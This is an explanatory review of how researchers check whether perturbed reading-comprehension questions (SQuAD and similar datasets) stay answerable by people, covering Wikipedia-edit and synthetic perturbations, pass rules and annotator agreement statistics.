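# Human answerability as a validity test for perturbed questions, and the problem of low annotator agreement

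## Question-answering tests, perturbed inputs and the need for a validity check

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from an accompanying text. Each test item consists of a passage, a question about it, and a gold answer, which is the answer the dataset records as correct. A system receives the passage and the question, and a scoring rule compares its response with the gold answer. To test robustness, researchers change the passage or the wording of the question in a way that should not affect the answer, then count how often the system fails on these perturbed inputs.

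A failure on a perturbed input counts against the system only if the gold answer is still right. Researchers usually check this by asking validators, often crowdworkers or students, to read the changed item and answer it. If the validators can give the gold answer under some stated rule, the item meets the condition of human answerability. This check is difficult because validators disagree, studies use different rules, and the right answer to a changed item is sometimes unclear.

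### The SQuAD format

Much of this work takes its format from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. In *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight the stretch of text, or span, that answers each question. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity. The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the gold answer is "gravity". The dataset holds 107,785 questions. At least two more workers answered each question in the portions that researchers use for testing, so a test question has several gold answers, which often differ by a word or two.

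In SQuAD 1.1, the version that became standard, every question has an answer somewhere in the passage, so a system can do well by picking the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed this with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look answerable. Each question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it and then, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A careless reader who is asked for the treaty's name gives the name of the act. The correct response is to abstain, which in current practice usually means outputting the word "unanswerable".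 On these questions, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0.

Workers had replaced a name, number or date with a different one in about a fifth of the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected. For example, the passage gives a projection from a third assessment report, and the question is about the fourth.

### Scores and drops

Exact match is the stricter of the two standard scores. It ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", then gives 1 if the response is identical to any gold answer and 0 otherwise. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches between their human readers came from extra words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives 0 for such a pair even though the two readers agree about the passage.

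Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words, treating the response and the gold answer as unordered collections of words. Precision, p, is the share of the response's words that also occur in the gold answer. Recall, r, is the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the response, and F1 = 2pr / (p + r). Suppose the gold answer is "monsoon trough" and the response is the longer phrase. Without "the", two of the response's four words match, so p = 2/4. Both gold words are present, so r = 1 and F1 = 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. When there are several gold answers, the scorer keeps the highest score. For example, SQuAD's *Jacksonville, Florida* page has a question about how many years people have lived in the area, and its gold answers include "thousands" and "thousands of years". The response "for thousands of years" scores 0.40 against the short answer and 0.86 against the long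 one, so it gets 0.86.

Researchers measure robustness by comparing the average score on perturbed items with the average on the originals. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, subtract one from the other. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, also divide the difference by the original score, which gives the relative drop. When they inserted misleading sentences into the passages of a multiple-choice reading test, the language model BERT's accuracy fell from 68.5 to 25.5, a drop of 43 points, or 62.8% of the original score.

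Ranking models by absolute or relative drop in score can give opposite results. In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested chat models on 442 questions whose passages Wikipedia editors had revised, and counted a response as right if it contained a gold answer. GPT-4o fell from 80.09% to 75.11%, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B from 35.29% to 32.13%. GPT-4o lost more points (4.98 against 3.16), but its relative drop was smaller (6.22% against 8.95%) because its starting score was higher. Falcon-7B had the largest relative drop among the chat models on these questions, 28.28%, falling from 145 right answers to 104 (32.81% to 23.53%). When a model's starting score is low, a few extra failures produce a large relative drop, and a few faulty items can cause those failures.

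These are also net figures, since some changes help models. Wu and colleagues collected 85 cases in which at least two models failed on the original passage and succeeded on the revised one. *The Illusion of Robustness*, a 2026 study of irrelevant text placed around a question, argues that overall accuracy can look steady while individual answers flip. It found that the effect on a given question carried over only partly from one type of irrelevant text to another, with an average correlation of 0.37 on one benchmark and 0.24 on a second. An average drop therefore gives little information about which items a system failed, and whether the gold answer is still correct after a change has to be checked for each item.

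### Three ways to make a hard item

Most robustness tests change items automatically. Changes that a program or model makes to test a system are called synthetic perturbations. Si and colleagues swapped neighboring letters, so that "parking" became "pakring". They changed only longer words that mattered to the question, because swaps throughout the text sometimes made it hard for people to read. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used a language model to rewrite whole items with synonyms and tested 23 models on the results. Other methods delete words, reorder them, or paraphrase the entire passage.

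Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, noted that text is harder to perturb than images, because faint noise does not change the subject of a photograph but most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They required that a human judge the recorded answer to be correct for the changed question and passage. To meet this condition, they left the original passage alone and added one sentence at the end. A program took the question, replaced some of its words with antonyms or with similar names and numbers, added a fake answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. In their best-known example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer, given in the passage, is John Elway. When they added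 a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

Jia and Liang then read 100 of one system's failures by hand and found one faulty item. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the added sentence still answered the question and contradicted the gold answer. One faulty item in 100 is a good result, but their method leaves the original sentences unchanged and has people filter the output. There is no reason to expect the same result from a program that rewrites the passage.

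Systems that have learned to abstain also fail such tests by calling answerable questions unanswerable. Tran and colleagues trained the model RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 and then added misleading sentences to the passages. Its answer changed from right to wrong on 8.0% of the questions, and from right to "unanswerable" on 20.5%. Both changes count as failures because the passages still contained the answer.

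Natural perturbations are changes that people made for their own reasons. Wu and colleagues take theirs from Wikipedia's edit history. They replace a SQuAD passage with another version of the same paragraph and keep the question and the gold answer. The changes are realistic, but the editors didn't know the question, and some were correcting facts or vandalizing the page.

In the remaining method, people write new questions from scratch. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted its answer, and a model then answered the same question. If the model's answer overlapped the worker's with an F1 above 40%, the model won and the worker tried again. This threshold keeps trivial differences between answers from counting as wins for the worker. For example, "New York City" against "New York" has a precision of 2/3 and a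 recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.8, so the model wins. Workers beat the weakest of three models with 59.4% of their questions and the strongest with 44.0%. Because these questions have no original item to support the gold answer, the only evidence for it, until someone checks, is the judgement of a worker who was paid to make the model fail.

An item that someone chose or wrote because a model gets it wrong is an adversarial example, whichever of these methods produced it.

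### World War V

SQuAD 2.0 contains a paragraph on the history of Jacksonville, Florida, which opens by stating that the city suffered from rapid urban sprawl after World War II. One of the questions is "What did Jacksonville suffer from following World War I?" The paragraph doesn't cover the years after World War I, so the correct response is "unanswerable", and "rapid urban sprawl" is a plausible but wrong answer.

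In another version of the Wikipedia article, a vandal had changed "World War II" in that sentence to "World War V". Wu and colleagues used the vandalized paragraph as a perturbed input. Two of their models, DistilBERT and SpanBERT, correctly output "unanswerable" for the original paragraph but "rapid urban sprawl" for the vandalized one.

Whether that was a mistake depends on how one reads the passage. Read literally, it still has nothing on World War I, so the question has no answer. But there has been no World War V, and an attentive reader will see that the sentence is corrupt and wonder what it originally said. The highways and new suburbs suggest the 1940s and 1950s, so the reader may restore "World War II", which also leaves the question without an answer. However, the paragraph goes on to describe what the city government did "After World War II", as if turning to a new period. A reader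 who notices this could decide that the damaged numeral was a "I", which would make "rapid urban sprawl" correct. This is the weakest of the three readings, but it is not unreasonable, and a validator working quickly might well settle on it.

The dataset cannot show whether the perturbed question is answerable, because its gold answer was written for the original passage. An automatic filter cannot show this either. Wu and colleagues keep an unanswerable question only if its plausible wrong answers still appear in the new passage, but the perturbation may also have introduced a correct answer. People therefore have to judge, and any definition of answerability must tell them whether they may correct obvious errors or use their knowledge of history. Under the simplest rule, which is to answer only from what the passage states, the label "unanswerable" is still correct and both models failed.

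### Four cases

If the vandal had typed "World War I" instead, the passage would falsely state that Jacksonville suffered from urban sprawl after that war. The filter would keep the item because "rapid urban sprawl" is still in the passage, and the gold answer would still be "unanswerable". A model that answered "rapid urban sprawl" would score 0 despite having read the passage correctly.

An item is sound here if its gold answer is right for the perturbed passage and question, and unsound otherwise. A model's response to either kind of item may or may not match the gold answer, which gives four cases.

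| Item | Response | Scored as | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound ("World War V", read strictly) | "unanswerable" | Right | The model withstood this change |
| Sound ("World War V", read strictly) | "rapid urban sprawl" | Wrong | Evidence of weakness |
| Unsound ("World War I") | "unanswerable" | Right | Undeserved credit: the model may have missed the change |
| Unsound ("World War I") | "rapid urban sprawl" | Wrong | No evidence of weakness: the model followed the text |

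A wrong response is evidence of weakness only if the item is sound, but a reported drop includes every wrong response. In an invented example, a model answers 100 original items correctly and then gets 20 of the perturbed versions wrong, a relative drop of 20%. Validators find ten unsound items, six among the failures and four among the successes. The model therefore failed 14 of the 90 sound items, or 15.6%. If researchers had checked only the failures, they would have removed six items but kept the four unsound items counted as successes, giving 14 failures out of 94, or 14.9%. The error is small here, but it grows with the number of unsound items among the successes.

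Some items are flawed before anyone perturbs them. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of their supposedly unanswerable questions and found that 7 had an answer in the passage. If validators reject the perturbed version of such an item, the perturbation did not cause the rejection. Distinguishing these items from ones that the perturbation made invalid requires a clean control, in which validators apply the same check to the original.

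### Systems that answer from changing text

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's manuals, and a language model answers from the results rather than from a fixed passage. Users phrase their questions differently and the documents change often, so these systems routinely receive perturbed inputs. In one comparison in *Out of Style* (2025), rewording the questions cut a retrieval system's score from 0.2346 to 0.1468, a relative drop of 37.42%. How worrying this drop is depends on whether the reworded questions kept their original meaning.

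Changes in the documents raise the same problem. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) is an audit of "answer churn", in which a system's answers change because the document collection it uses has changed. A changed answer may be an error or may be correct given the new text, so counting the changes does not show which are errors.

Gold answers sometimes remain well supported after the documents change. *Still Fresh?* (2026) took 203 questions that programmers had asked in 2023 and 2024 about LangChain, a software toolkit, and checked the recorded answers against the 2025 versions of the relevant documents. All but one of the 640 key facts in those answers were still supported, meaning that at least one relevant document in the collection supported them. A SQuAD item has a stricter condition, because the single passage given to the reader must be enough to answer the question. Even when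 the collection contains the answer, a retrieval system may well fetch a different document.

The risk of giving models undeserved credit on perturbed questions deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) compares revised Wikipedia passages with the versions in several models' training data. The models' accuracy generally fell as the passages diverged from the training versions, while people's accuracy hardly changed. A plausible explanation is that the models rely partly on what they memorized. A model that does so will sometimes give the old answer after the text has changed, and if nobody has updated the gold answer, that answer will count as correct.

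## A human answerability check step by step: the Wikipedia-edit study

Wu and colleagues, whose test items include the "World War V" paragraph, describe their human check in enough detail to follow each step. They took 210 cases in which a Wikipedia edit had caused at least one model to fail, and found that people could still give the gold answer in 86% of them. In the abstract, they also state that human performance "remains stable" on two larger test sets, but they report no human check for those sets.

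### From revision history to test set

The researchers started from the development sets of SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, which are public and stand in for the private test sets. For each Wikipedia article in them, a program extracted the full revision history, removed the markup, and compared each revision with the one before it. When an editor had changed a paragraph, the program stored the older and newer versions as a pair if both were longer than 500 characters. It then looked for SQuAD passages that matched an older version word for word. If a passage matched several pairs, the program picked one at random.

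The next step kept an answerable question only if all of its gold answers still appeared in the newer paragraph, and an unanswerable question only if its plausible wrong answers did. This step only matched strings, so it could not detect changes in the meaning of the surrounding sentence. If an editor changed "Denver won the game" to "Denver lost the game", the gold answer to "Who won the game?" would still be in the passage, and the question would stay in the test set with a wrong answer.

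The edits generally had little effect on the models' performance. The researchers first tested 16 encoder models, an older type that includes BERT. In this study, these models answered by marking a span in the passage instead of writing a reply. On the edited SQuAD 2.0 passages, no model's F1 fell by more than 1.52% of its original value. The largest drop on answerable questions alone was 3.06%, and ten models improved on unanswerable questions.

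### Choosing the 210 cases

To study the failures, the researchers collected the 384 questions from SQuAD 2.0 that at least one of the 16 models had answered correctly from the original passage and wrongly from the edited one. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, February 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the exact thresholds. For an answerable question, the response to the original passage had to match a gold answer exactly, and the response to the edited passage had to share no words with any gold answer or be an abstention. For an unanswerable question, the model had to abstain on the original passage and answer with a span on the edited one. These thresholds exclude near misses, such as a response with one extra word.

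Removing duplicates left the researchers with 210 distinct pairs of paragraphs for the human check. They do not explain which question they kept when a pair had several failures. A case qualified if at least one of the 16 models failed on it. The sample therefore represents model failures, so its validity rate does not estimate how often Wikipedia edits in general leave a question answerable.

These cases were worth checking in particular because they came disproportionately from passages in which an editor had changed the sentence containing the answer. For comparison, the researchers drew an equal number of questions that all 16 models had answered correctly both before and after the edit. The sentence containing the answer was the same in both versions for 71.5% of the answerable questions that every model got right, but for only 34.5% of the failures. The kind of edit mattered much less,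 since copy editing, elaboration and even vandalism appeared at similar rates in both groups.

### The protocol

Two annotators received the same items, each showing the edited passage and the question but not the original passage. The researchers instructed them to select the shortest continuous span that answered the question, or to leave the answer blank if they believed the question had no answer. The researchers also explained that they would compare the responses with the gold answers only to decide whether people could answer the question.

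Wu and colleagues then scored each response 1 or 0. For an answerable question, a span scored 1 if it contained at least one of the gold answers. For an unanswerable question, the correct response was a blank. A span could include extra words but could not omit part of the gold answer. If the gold answer is "monsoon trough", "movement of the monsoon trough" passes and "trough" fails. An annotator could pass every answerable question by selecting the whole passage, although the instruction to choose the shortest span makes that unlikely.

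The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, from these scores rather than from the answers themselves. Two annotators who picked different wrong spans therefore counted as agreeing, because both scored 0. When the scores differed, a third annotator answered the question, and the majority decided whether the item was valid. An item was valid if two annotators answered it correctly. If the first two both failed, the item was invalid and was not shown to the third.

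The annotators were university students in the United Kingdom and China who earned 40 pence per item, or £12 an hour at two minutes per item. The researchers asked them to time themselves on some trial items but do not report the times. They also do not report the students' level of English, which could matter for questions written to mislead a careless reader.

### The 29 rejected items

The annotators judged 181 of the 210 cases valid (86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 90%), and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77. The third annotator probably had little influence on the result, since if each of the first two passed about 86% of the cases, that kappa means they disagreed on roughly a dozen.

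That leaves 29 items that people failed. Wu and colleagues checked these by hand and attributed 26 of them (89.7%) to the difficulty of the question rather than the edit. All 26 are unanswerable questions, which they think people might have failed even with the original passage. If they are right, the edits caused at most three failures among the 210 items.

However, this is a judgement about what people would have done. The researchers report no control in which annotators answered from the original passages, so we don't know how many of the 26 they would have failed without the edits. The paper's wording is suitably cautious ("may stem", "might fail"), but the conclusion that the edits were mostly harmless depends on this judgement.

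On each of the 26 items labelled unanswerable, the model failed by giving a span when it should have abstained, and at least two people then did the same. A tempting wrong answer may have fooled all of them. But the passage may instead support an answer, either because the edit introduced one or because the question was faulty from the start, as some in SQuAD 2.0 are. In both of these cases, the model read the passage correctly and the gold answer is wrong.

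The audit may show that the Wikipedia editors were not at fault, but it does not make the items any more answerable, so a model's failure on them is still poor evidence that the model is weak.

The researchers do not report how many of the 210 questions were unanswerable. In the larger test set they later built from SQuAD 2.0, 51% were. If the share was similar here, people failed about a quarter of the unanswerable questions but no more than 3% of the answerable ones, a difference that the overall rate of 86% does not show.

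### Four other datasets

In the 2026 paper, the researchers ran the same kind of check on chat models' failures on four more datasets. BoolQ has yes/no questions, DROP requires counting or arithmetic, HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles, and TyDi QA has questions from people looking for information. The annotators checked 50 randomly chosen failures for BoolQ and HotpotQA, and every failure for DROP and TyDi QA.

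| Dataset | Failures checked | Valid | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 210 | 86% | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 88% | 0.60 |
| TyDi QA | All (number not reported) | 87.5% | 0.52 |
| DROP | All (number not reported) | 85.7% | 0.46 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 72% | 0.54 |

Wu and colleagues explain the low figure for BoolQ much as they explain the 29 rejected items. They write that in most cases the original question was poor, and people could not have chosen the right label even from the original passage. For example, "do you need a visa to visit oman" is ambiguous because the answer depends on who is traveling. Other questions ask for information that was never in the passage. This explanation is believable, but Wu and colleagues do not report how many such cases there were.

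Another possible explanation, which the researchers do not discuss, is that some edits reversed the correct answers to BoolQ questions. The study's filter searches the edited passage for the gold answer, but a yes/no question has no answer string to search for, and the researchers don't describe a substitute. If BoolQ items went through without an equivalent test, annotators may have been marked wrong for answering correctly from the edited passage.

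Agreement was lower on all four of these datasets than on SQuAD 2.0, which the researchers don't comment on. Lower agreement makes the validity rates less certain. If each of the first two BoolQ annotators passed 72% of the items, a kappa of 0.54 implies that they disagreed on about nine of the 50. One person decided those nine items, and depending on their answers, the validity rate could have been anywhere between about 63% and 81%.

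### Sixteen synthetic methods

The 2026 paper also compares Wikipedia edits with 16 synthetic perturbations of SQuAD 2.0 passages. For each method, the researchers drew 50 questions on which the perturbation had made GPT-3.5 fail. They shuffled all 800 items so that annotators would not see one method at a time, and applied the same protocol. Kappa was 0.81. The last column of the table gives GPT-3.5's relative change in score on the full perturbed set, before anyone selected failures.

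| Perturbation | People correct | GPT-3.5's change |
|---|---|---|
| Split words in two | 74% | −1.52% |
| Insert random characters | 70% | −3.60% |
| Remove a run of words | 68% | −1.20% |
| Imitate scanning errors | 64% | −1.31% |
| Insert words that a language model predicts | 64% | −1.66% |
| Substitute synonyms from a paraphrase database | 62% | −7.60% |
| Swap neighboring letters inside words | 60% | −3.34% |
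| Swap neighboring words | 60% | −1.80% |
| Delete random words | 60% | −1.70% |
| Insert words with similar word vectors | 58% | −5.15% |
| Substitute random characters | 56% | −2.81% |
| Swap letters without restriction | 52% | −3.53% |
| Substitute words that a language model predicts | 48% | −1.57% |
| Paraphrase the whole passage | 48% | −0.99% |
| Rewrite the passage in another style | 46% | −1.52% |
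| Add a distractor sentence | 28% | −11.98% |

People gave the gold answer to 459 of the 800 items, or 57%. Even the best method's rate was below the 86% for Wikipedia edits. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural perturbations are generally more valid than synthetic ones. The gap is large enough that this may well be true, but the two samples differ in more than the type of perturbation.

The natural cases are failures by any of 16 encoder models, while the synthetic ones are failures by GPT-3.5 alone. This affects which questions end up in each sample. Inserting random characters lowered GPT-3.5's score by 0.86% on answerable questions and by 15.8% on unanswerable ones, so the 50 items for that method probably include many unanswerable questions, which people found hardest in the natural sample. Without the number of unanswerable questions in each sample, or a clean control for either,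 readers cannot separate the effect of the perturbation from the difficulty of the original questions.

The strength of the perturbation matters too. In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues report setting the character-level and word-level methods to a rate of 30%, the default in the software they used. A lower rate would presumably leave more of the text readable and more of the items valid.

The distractor sentences caused GPT-3.5's largest loss and also have by far the lowest validity rate. Jia and Liang found just one faulty item in 100 in their own version of this test, but they had people filter the added sentences, and their dataset had no unanswerable questions. They also judged whether the gold answer was still correct, whereas the students had to find the answer themselves. A distractor can mislead a reader without making the gold answer wrong, so the 28% may partly measure how well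 the sentences fool people.

The researchers make a small mistake in reading this table. They say that distractor sentences, word splitting and one form of word insertion cause especially large drops across models, and they call those drops questionable because of "low human-verified validity scores". But word splitting has the highest validity score of the 16.

### The challenge sets

The headline losses in the 2026 paper come from two "challenge sets" that Wu and colleagues built to concentrate the encoder models' failures. For each pair of paragraphs, they treated first the older version and then the newer one as the original. A failure meant that a model matched the gold answer exactly on the original but scored an F1 below 0.4 on the perturbed version, and they counted failures in each direction over all questions and all 16 models. They kept the direction with more failures, so the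 "perturbed" passage may be the older one. They also dropped any question that no model had failed.

The set from SQuAD 1.1 has 234 questions, all answerable. The set from SQuAD 2.0 has 442, of which 226 are unanswerable. The researchers then tested the generative models on both sets.

Human performance supposedly remains stable on these sets. The only human evidence from SQuAD passages with natural edits is the check of the 210 cases, and it doesn't support the claim. None of those cases came from the SQuAD 1.1 test set. The cases from SQuAD 2.0 probably overlap with the second challenge set, but the researchers chose them by a different rule. More fundamentally, showing stability would require people to answer the questions from both the original and the edited passages, and the researchers report human answers only for the edited ones.

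*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, the companion study, provides better evidence. In it, people's accuracy hardly changed as passages diverged from the versions in models' training data. For this check, the researchers drew equal numbers of questions from each level of similarity in four datasets, whether or not a model had failed on them, and again used two annotators, with a third for disagreements. The result makes it unlikely that Wikipedia edits generally ruin questions, but it is only weak evidence about the challenge sets, where the researchers searched for the edits and questions that caused the most failures.

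The missing check matters most for the SQuAD 2.0 set. If people would fail 14% of its items, as they did among the 210 cases, about 61 of the 442 are invalid. GPT-4o's score on this set fell by about five points, a net loss of 22 questions. There could easily be enough invalid items to explain that loss, though nothing shows that they caused it. The SQuAD 1.1 result is more reliable, because that set contains none of the unanswerable questions that accounted for at least 26 of the 29 rejected items. GPT-4o's score there fell from 93.16% to 85.9%, a loss of 17 of 234 questions, and most of those losses are probably real.

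In one example from the SQuAD 1.1 set, a paragraph lists notable business graduates of the University of Chicago, and the question is which Goldman Sachs CEO is among them. The answer is Jon Corzine. The perturbed version has a longer list that includes a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs who became CEO of another firm, and GPT-3.5 named that person instead. A careful reader would not make this mistake, so the item is sound.

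The example from the SQuAD 2.0 set is less clear. The passage describes the authors who write and edit the chapters of a report, and the question is "Who has the responsibility for publishing materials?" The gold response is to abstain, since neither version of the passage mentions publishing. Given the perturbed version, the chat model Mistral-7B named the coordinating lead authors, who assemble the contributions and make sure they meet the formatting requirements. That answer is wrong on a strict reading, but some validators would surely have given it too.

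Scoring adds a smaller source of error. The researchers checked their scoring rule for chat models by hand on 468 responses. Of the responses marked right, 99.8% were right, but about one in twenty of those marked wrong was also right.

All 42 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest in the companion study, OLMo 2 and OLMoE, are about the same age. Models in use at the end of 2026 are far more capable, so these losses are not reliable estimates of how current systems would do.

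### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The abstract of the 2025 version does not claim that human performance remains stable, although the introductions of both papers describe people as "almost undeterred" by the edits. In 2025 the human check covered only the 210 cases. The audit, the checks on four further datasets and the synthetic comparison all came later. The researchers thank reviewers from several rounds, whose feedback may account for some of these additions.

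The model results changed as well. The 2025 version covered nine datasets, including three from AdversarialQA, which Bartolo and colleagues built by having people write questions to beat a model. Average losses on those three were between 11% and 13%, and the 2026 paper doesn't include any of them.

The largest change is in DROP. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported an average loss of 22.24% across 13 chat models and concluded that natural edits significantly impair a model's ability to reason with numbers. Among the nine of those models with a DROP result in both versions, the average loss fell from 24.8% to 3.4%. Llama-3.2-1B's loss fell from 43.23% to 9.98%, and Falcon3-7B went from a 31.74% loss to a 2.04% gain. Losses on HotpotQA also shrank, and several models now improve on TyDi QA.

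The two papers describe how the test sets were built in almost the same words, and the later one does not mention that its results differ. A stricter filter or a corrected error could explain a change of this size, among other possibilities. The 85.7% validity rate for DROP applies to the failures in the 2026 version and should not be used to defend the much larger losses from 2025.

An appendix to the 2025 version includes a useful result that was later dropped. It reports how much performance 11 generative models lost on the full sets of edited SQuAD passages, before any search for failures. All but one of the losses were below 1.4%, and two of the models improved slightly on one of the sets. The exception was Falcon-7B, which lost 5.38% on the full set from SQuAD 2.0 and 28.28% on the challenge set from the same dataset.

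## How the pass rule and the validators' task change the result

The 86% that Wu and colleagues found is similar to the rates that Bartolo and colleagues published for questions written to beat a model, but Wu and colleagues used a much stricter pass rule. Bartolo and colleagues' rates were 87.95% for questions written against BiDAF (the weakest of their three models), 85.41% for BERT and 82.63% for RoBERTa. In both studies, people read a passage and a question and highlighted the answer themselves, without seeing the gold answer. Wu and colleagues required two correct answers from at most three people, while Bartolo and colleagues accepted a question if any one of three non-expert validators matched the writer's answer.

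Bartolo and colleagues applied this check to their validation and test sets. They removed every question that failed it, along with all the work of any writer whose questions passed less than half the time. Stronger models may have pushed writers toward harder questions or toward more faulty ones. The falling pass rate fits both explanations, and so do the human scores. Across the three test sets, the F1 of a randomly chosen validator falls from 78.5 to 76.9 to 73.7, while exact match rises from 62.6 to 63.9 and then falls to 58.7.

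The researchers acknowledge that quality and difficulty become harder to separate as the models improve. They also warn that their check "can inevitably result in valid questions being discarded", and say its main purpose was to allow a fair comparison between the three datasets. The check is reasonable for that purpose, but not all of the 12% to 17% of questions that failed it are faulty.

### What the rule alone can do

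Suppose three validators work independently, and each has a probability p = 0.75 of giving the gold answer to any item. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, or 98.4%. A majority succeeds with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 84.4%, and all three succeed with probability p³, or 42.2%. The same people answering the same items could therefore produce any of these three validity rates, depending on the pass rule. Wu and colleagues used the majority rule.

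The same calculation can also estimate p from a pass rate. Under the one-of-three rule, a pass rate of 87.95% corresponds to p of about 0.51. Under the majority rule, 86% corresponds to about 0.77. Two published rates about two points apart could therefore come from validators who succeed about half the time in one study and about three quarters of the time in the other.

These figures assume that every item is equally hard, which is never true. The table keeps the average success rate at 75% and varies only how difficulty is spread across items.

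| Items | At least one of three | Majority | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each validator has a 75% chance on every item | 98.4% | 84.4% | 42.2% |
| Half the items are certain, half are a coin toss | 93.8% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Everyone gets three quarters right and nobody gets the rest | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The rule matters most when validators often disagree about individual items. If they always succeed or fail together, it makes no difference.

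A lenient rule also accepts more faulty items. Suppose the gold answer is wrong, but each validator has a 20% chance of giving it anyway, perhaps by making the same mistake as the writer. The item then passes 48.8% of the time under the one-of-three rule, 10.4% under a majority rule and 0.8% if all three must succeed. A strict rule rejects more sound questions. If each validator has a 50% chance of answering a sound question correctly, the question fails 12.5% of the time under the one-of-three rule and 87.5% of the time if all three must succeed.

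Since neither error is avoidable, it helps to know whether a study's conclusions depend on the rule. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests models on paraphrased questions with language models as judges, repeated its analysis using only the paraphrases that every judge considered equivalent to the original. The main patterns did not change. This is better evidence than a high pass rate under a single rule, although language-model judges may make the same mistakes.

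Some pass rules accept or reject all of a writer's questions together instead of judging each one. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had crowdworkers check about 20% of the questions they collected. If at least 20% of a writer's checked examples were wrong, the researchers discarded all of that writer's work. With ten checked questions per writer, someone with a true error rate of 10% would have a 26% chance of being rejected, and someone with an error rate of 30% would have a 15% chance of being accepted. The rule removes many careless writers, but nobody checked most of the surviving questions, so it doesn't give a validity rate for the dataset.

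### Calling a question answerable and answering it

Si and colleagues let their validators reject questions. Professional annotators answered 50 questions drawn from the original multiple-choice test and 50 from each of its four perturbed versions. Each question had an extra option, "unanswerable", and annotators who chose it had to choose a reason from a list of five: missing key information, conflicting information, text they could not interpret, no correct option, or several correct options. Recording the reasons separates faults that a simple count of failures would combine, such as a damaged passage and a question with two right answers.

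| Test set | Valid | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading sentences added to the passage | 98% | 89.8% |
| Neighboring letters swapped | 100% | 94.0% |
| New wrong options taken from the passage | 98% | 95.9% |
| New wrong options written by a model | 98% | 93.9% |

The "valid" column gives the share of questions that annotators considered answerable. The "correct" column apparently excludes the questions they rejected, since 89.8% is 44 out of 49 and can't be a whole number out of 50. Across the four perturbed sets, annotators rejected 3 of 200 questions and answered 13 of the other 197 incorrectly.

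Those 13 questions count as valid. An annotator who confidently picks the wrong option has still treated the question as answerable, so the valid rate does not show when a perturbation has made a different option correct. That change can lower the correct rate, but a sound question that misleads people also lowers it.

Si and colleagues read the wrong answers and attributed them to ordinary human error, such as misunderstanding the original text. They may be right about individual cases, but the annotators made no errors on the 50 original questions. If the perturbations had no effect and annotators made errors at the same rate on all questions (13 in 197), they would get all 50 right only about 3% of the time. The perturbations more likely made some questions harder for people, which would not make those questions unsound.

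The samples are also small. A valid rate of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

### Assigning a label

Tests of text classifiers need a different human check, because there is no question to answer. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a review as positive or negative. To attack it, a program replaces words in the review until the classifier changes its label. Researchers then check whether people would still assign the original label.

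Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people to judge texts from nine such attacks. The texts were reviews of films and businesses, none longer than 50 words. Each person labelled five attacked reviews and five originals, in random order, and never saw two versions of the same review. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the attacked reviews and 88.78% of the originals. These are shares of individual judgements, so there is no pass rule for an item.

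| Attack | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

The first four attacks do not differ significantly from the originals, but the last two are close to the 50% that people would get by guessing. An overall average for "adversarial text" is therefore not very meaningful.

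Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants put 28.14% of the attacked reviews in a different class from the original, and conclude that the attacks change how people understand the text. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, which suggests that the attacks are responsible for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

Guessing can raise scores considerably in a task with two labels. Under a simple model in which people either recognize the sentiment or guess at random, the share who recognize it is 2p − 1, where p is the share of correct labels. This gives 78% for the originals, 44% for the attacked reviews as a whole, and 11% for BAE and CLARE. The model is crude, since an attack can reverse the sentiment of a review instead of hiding it. Still, a rate of 72% is weaker evidence of understanding here than in a reading task, where people are unlikely to highlight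 the right span by luck.

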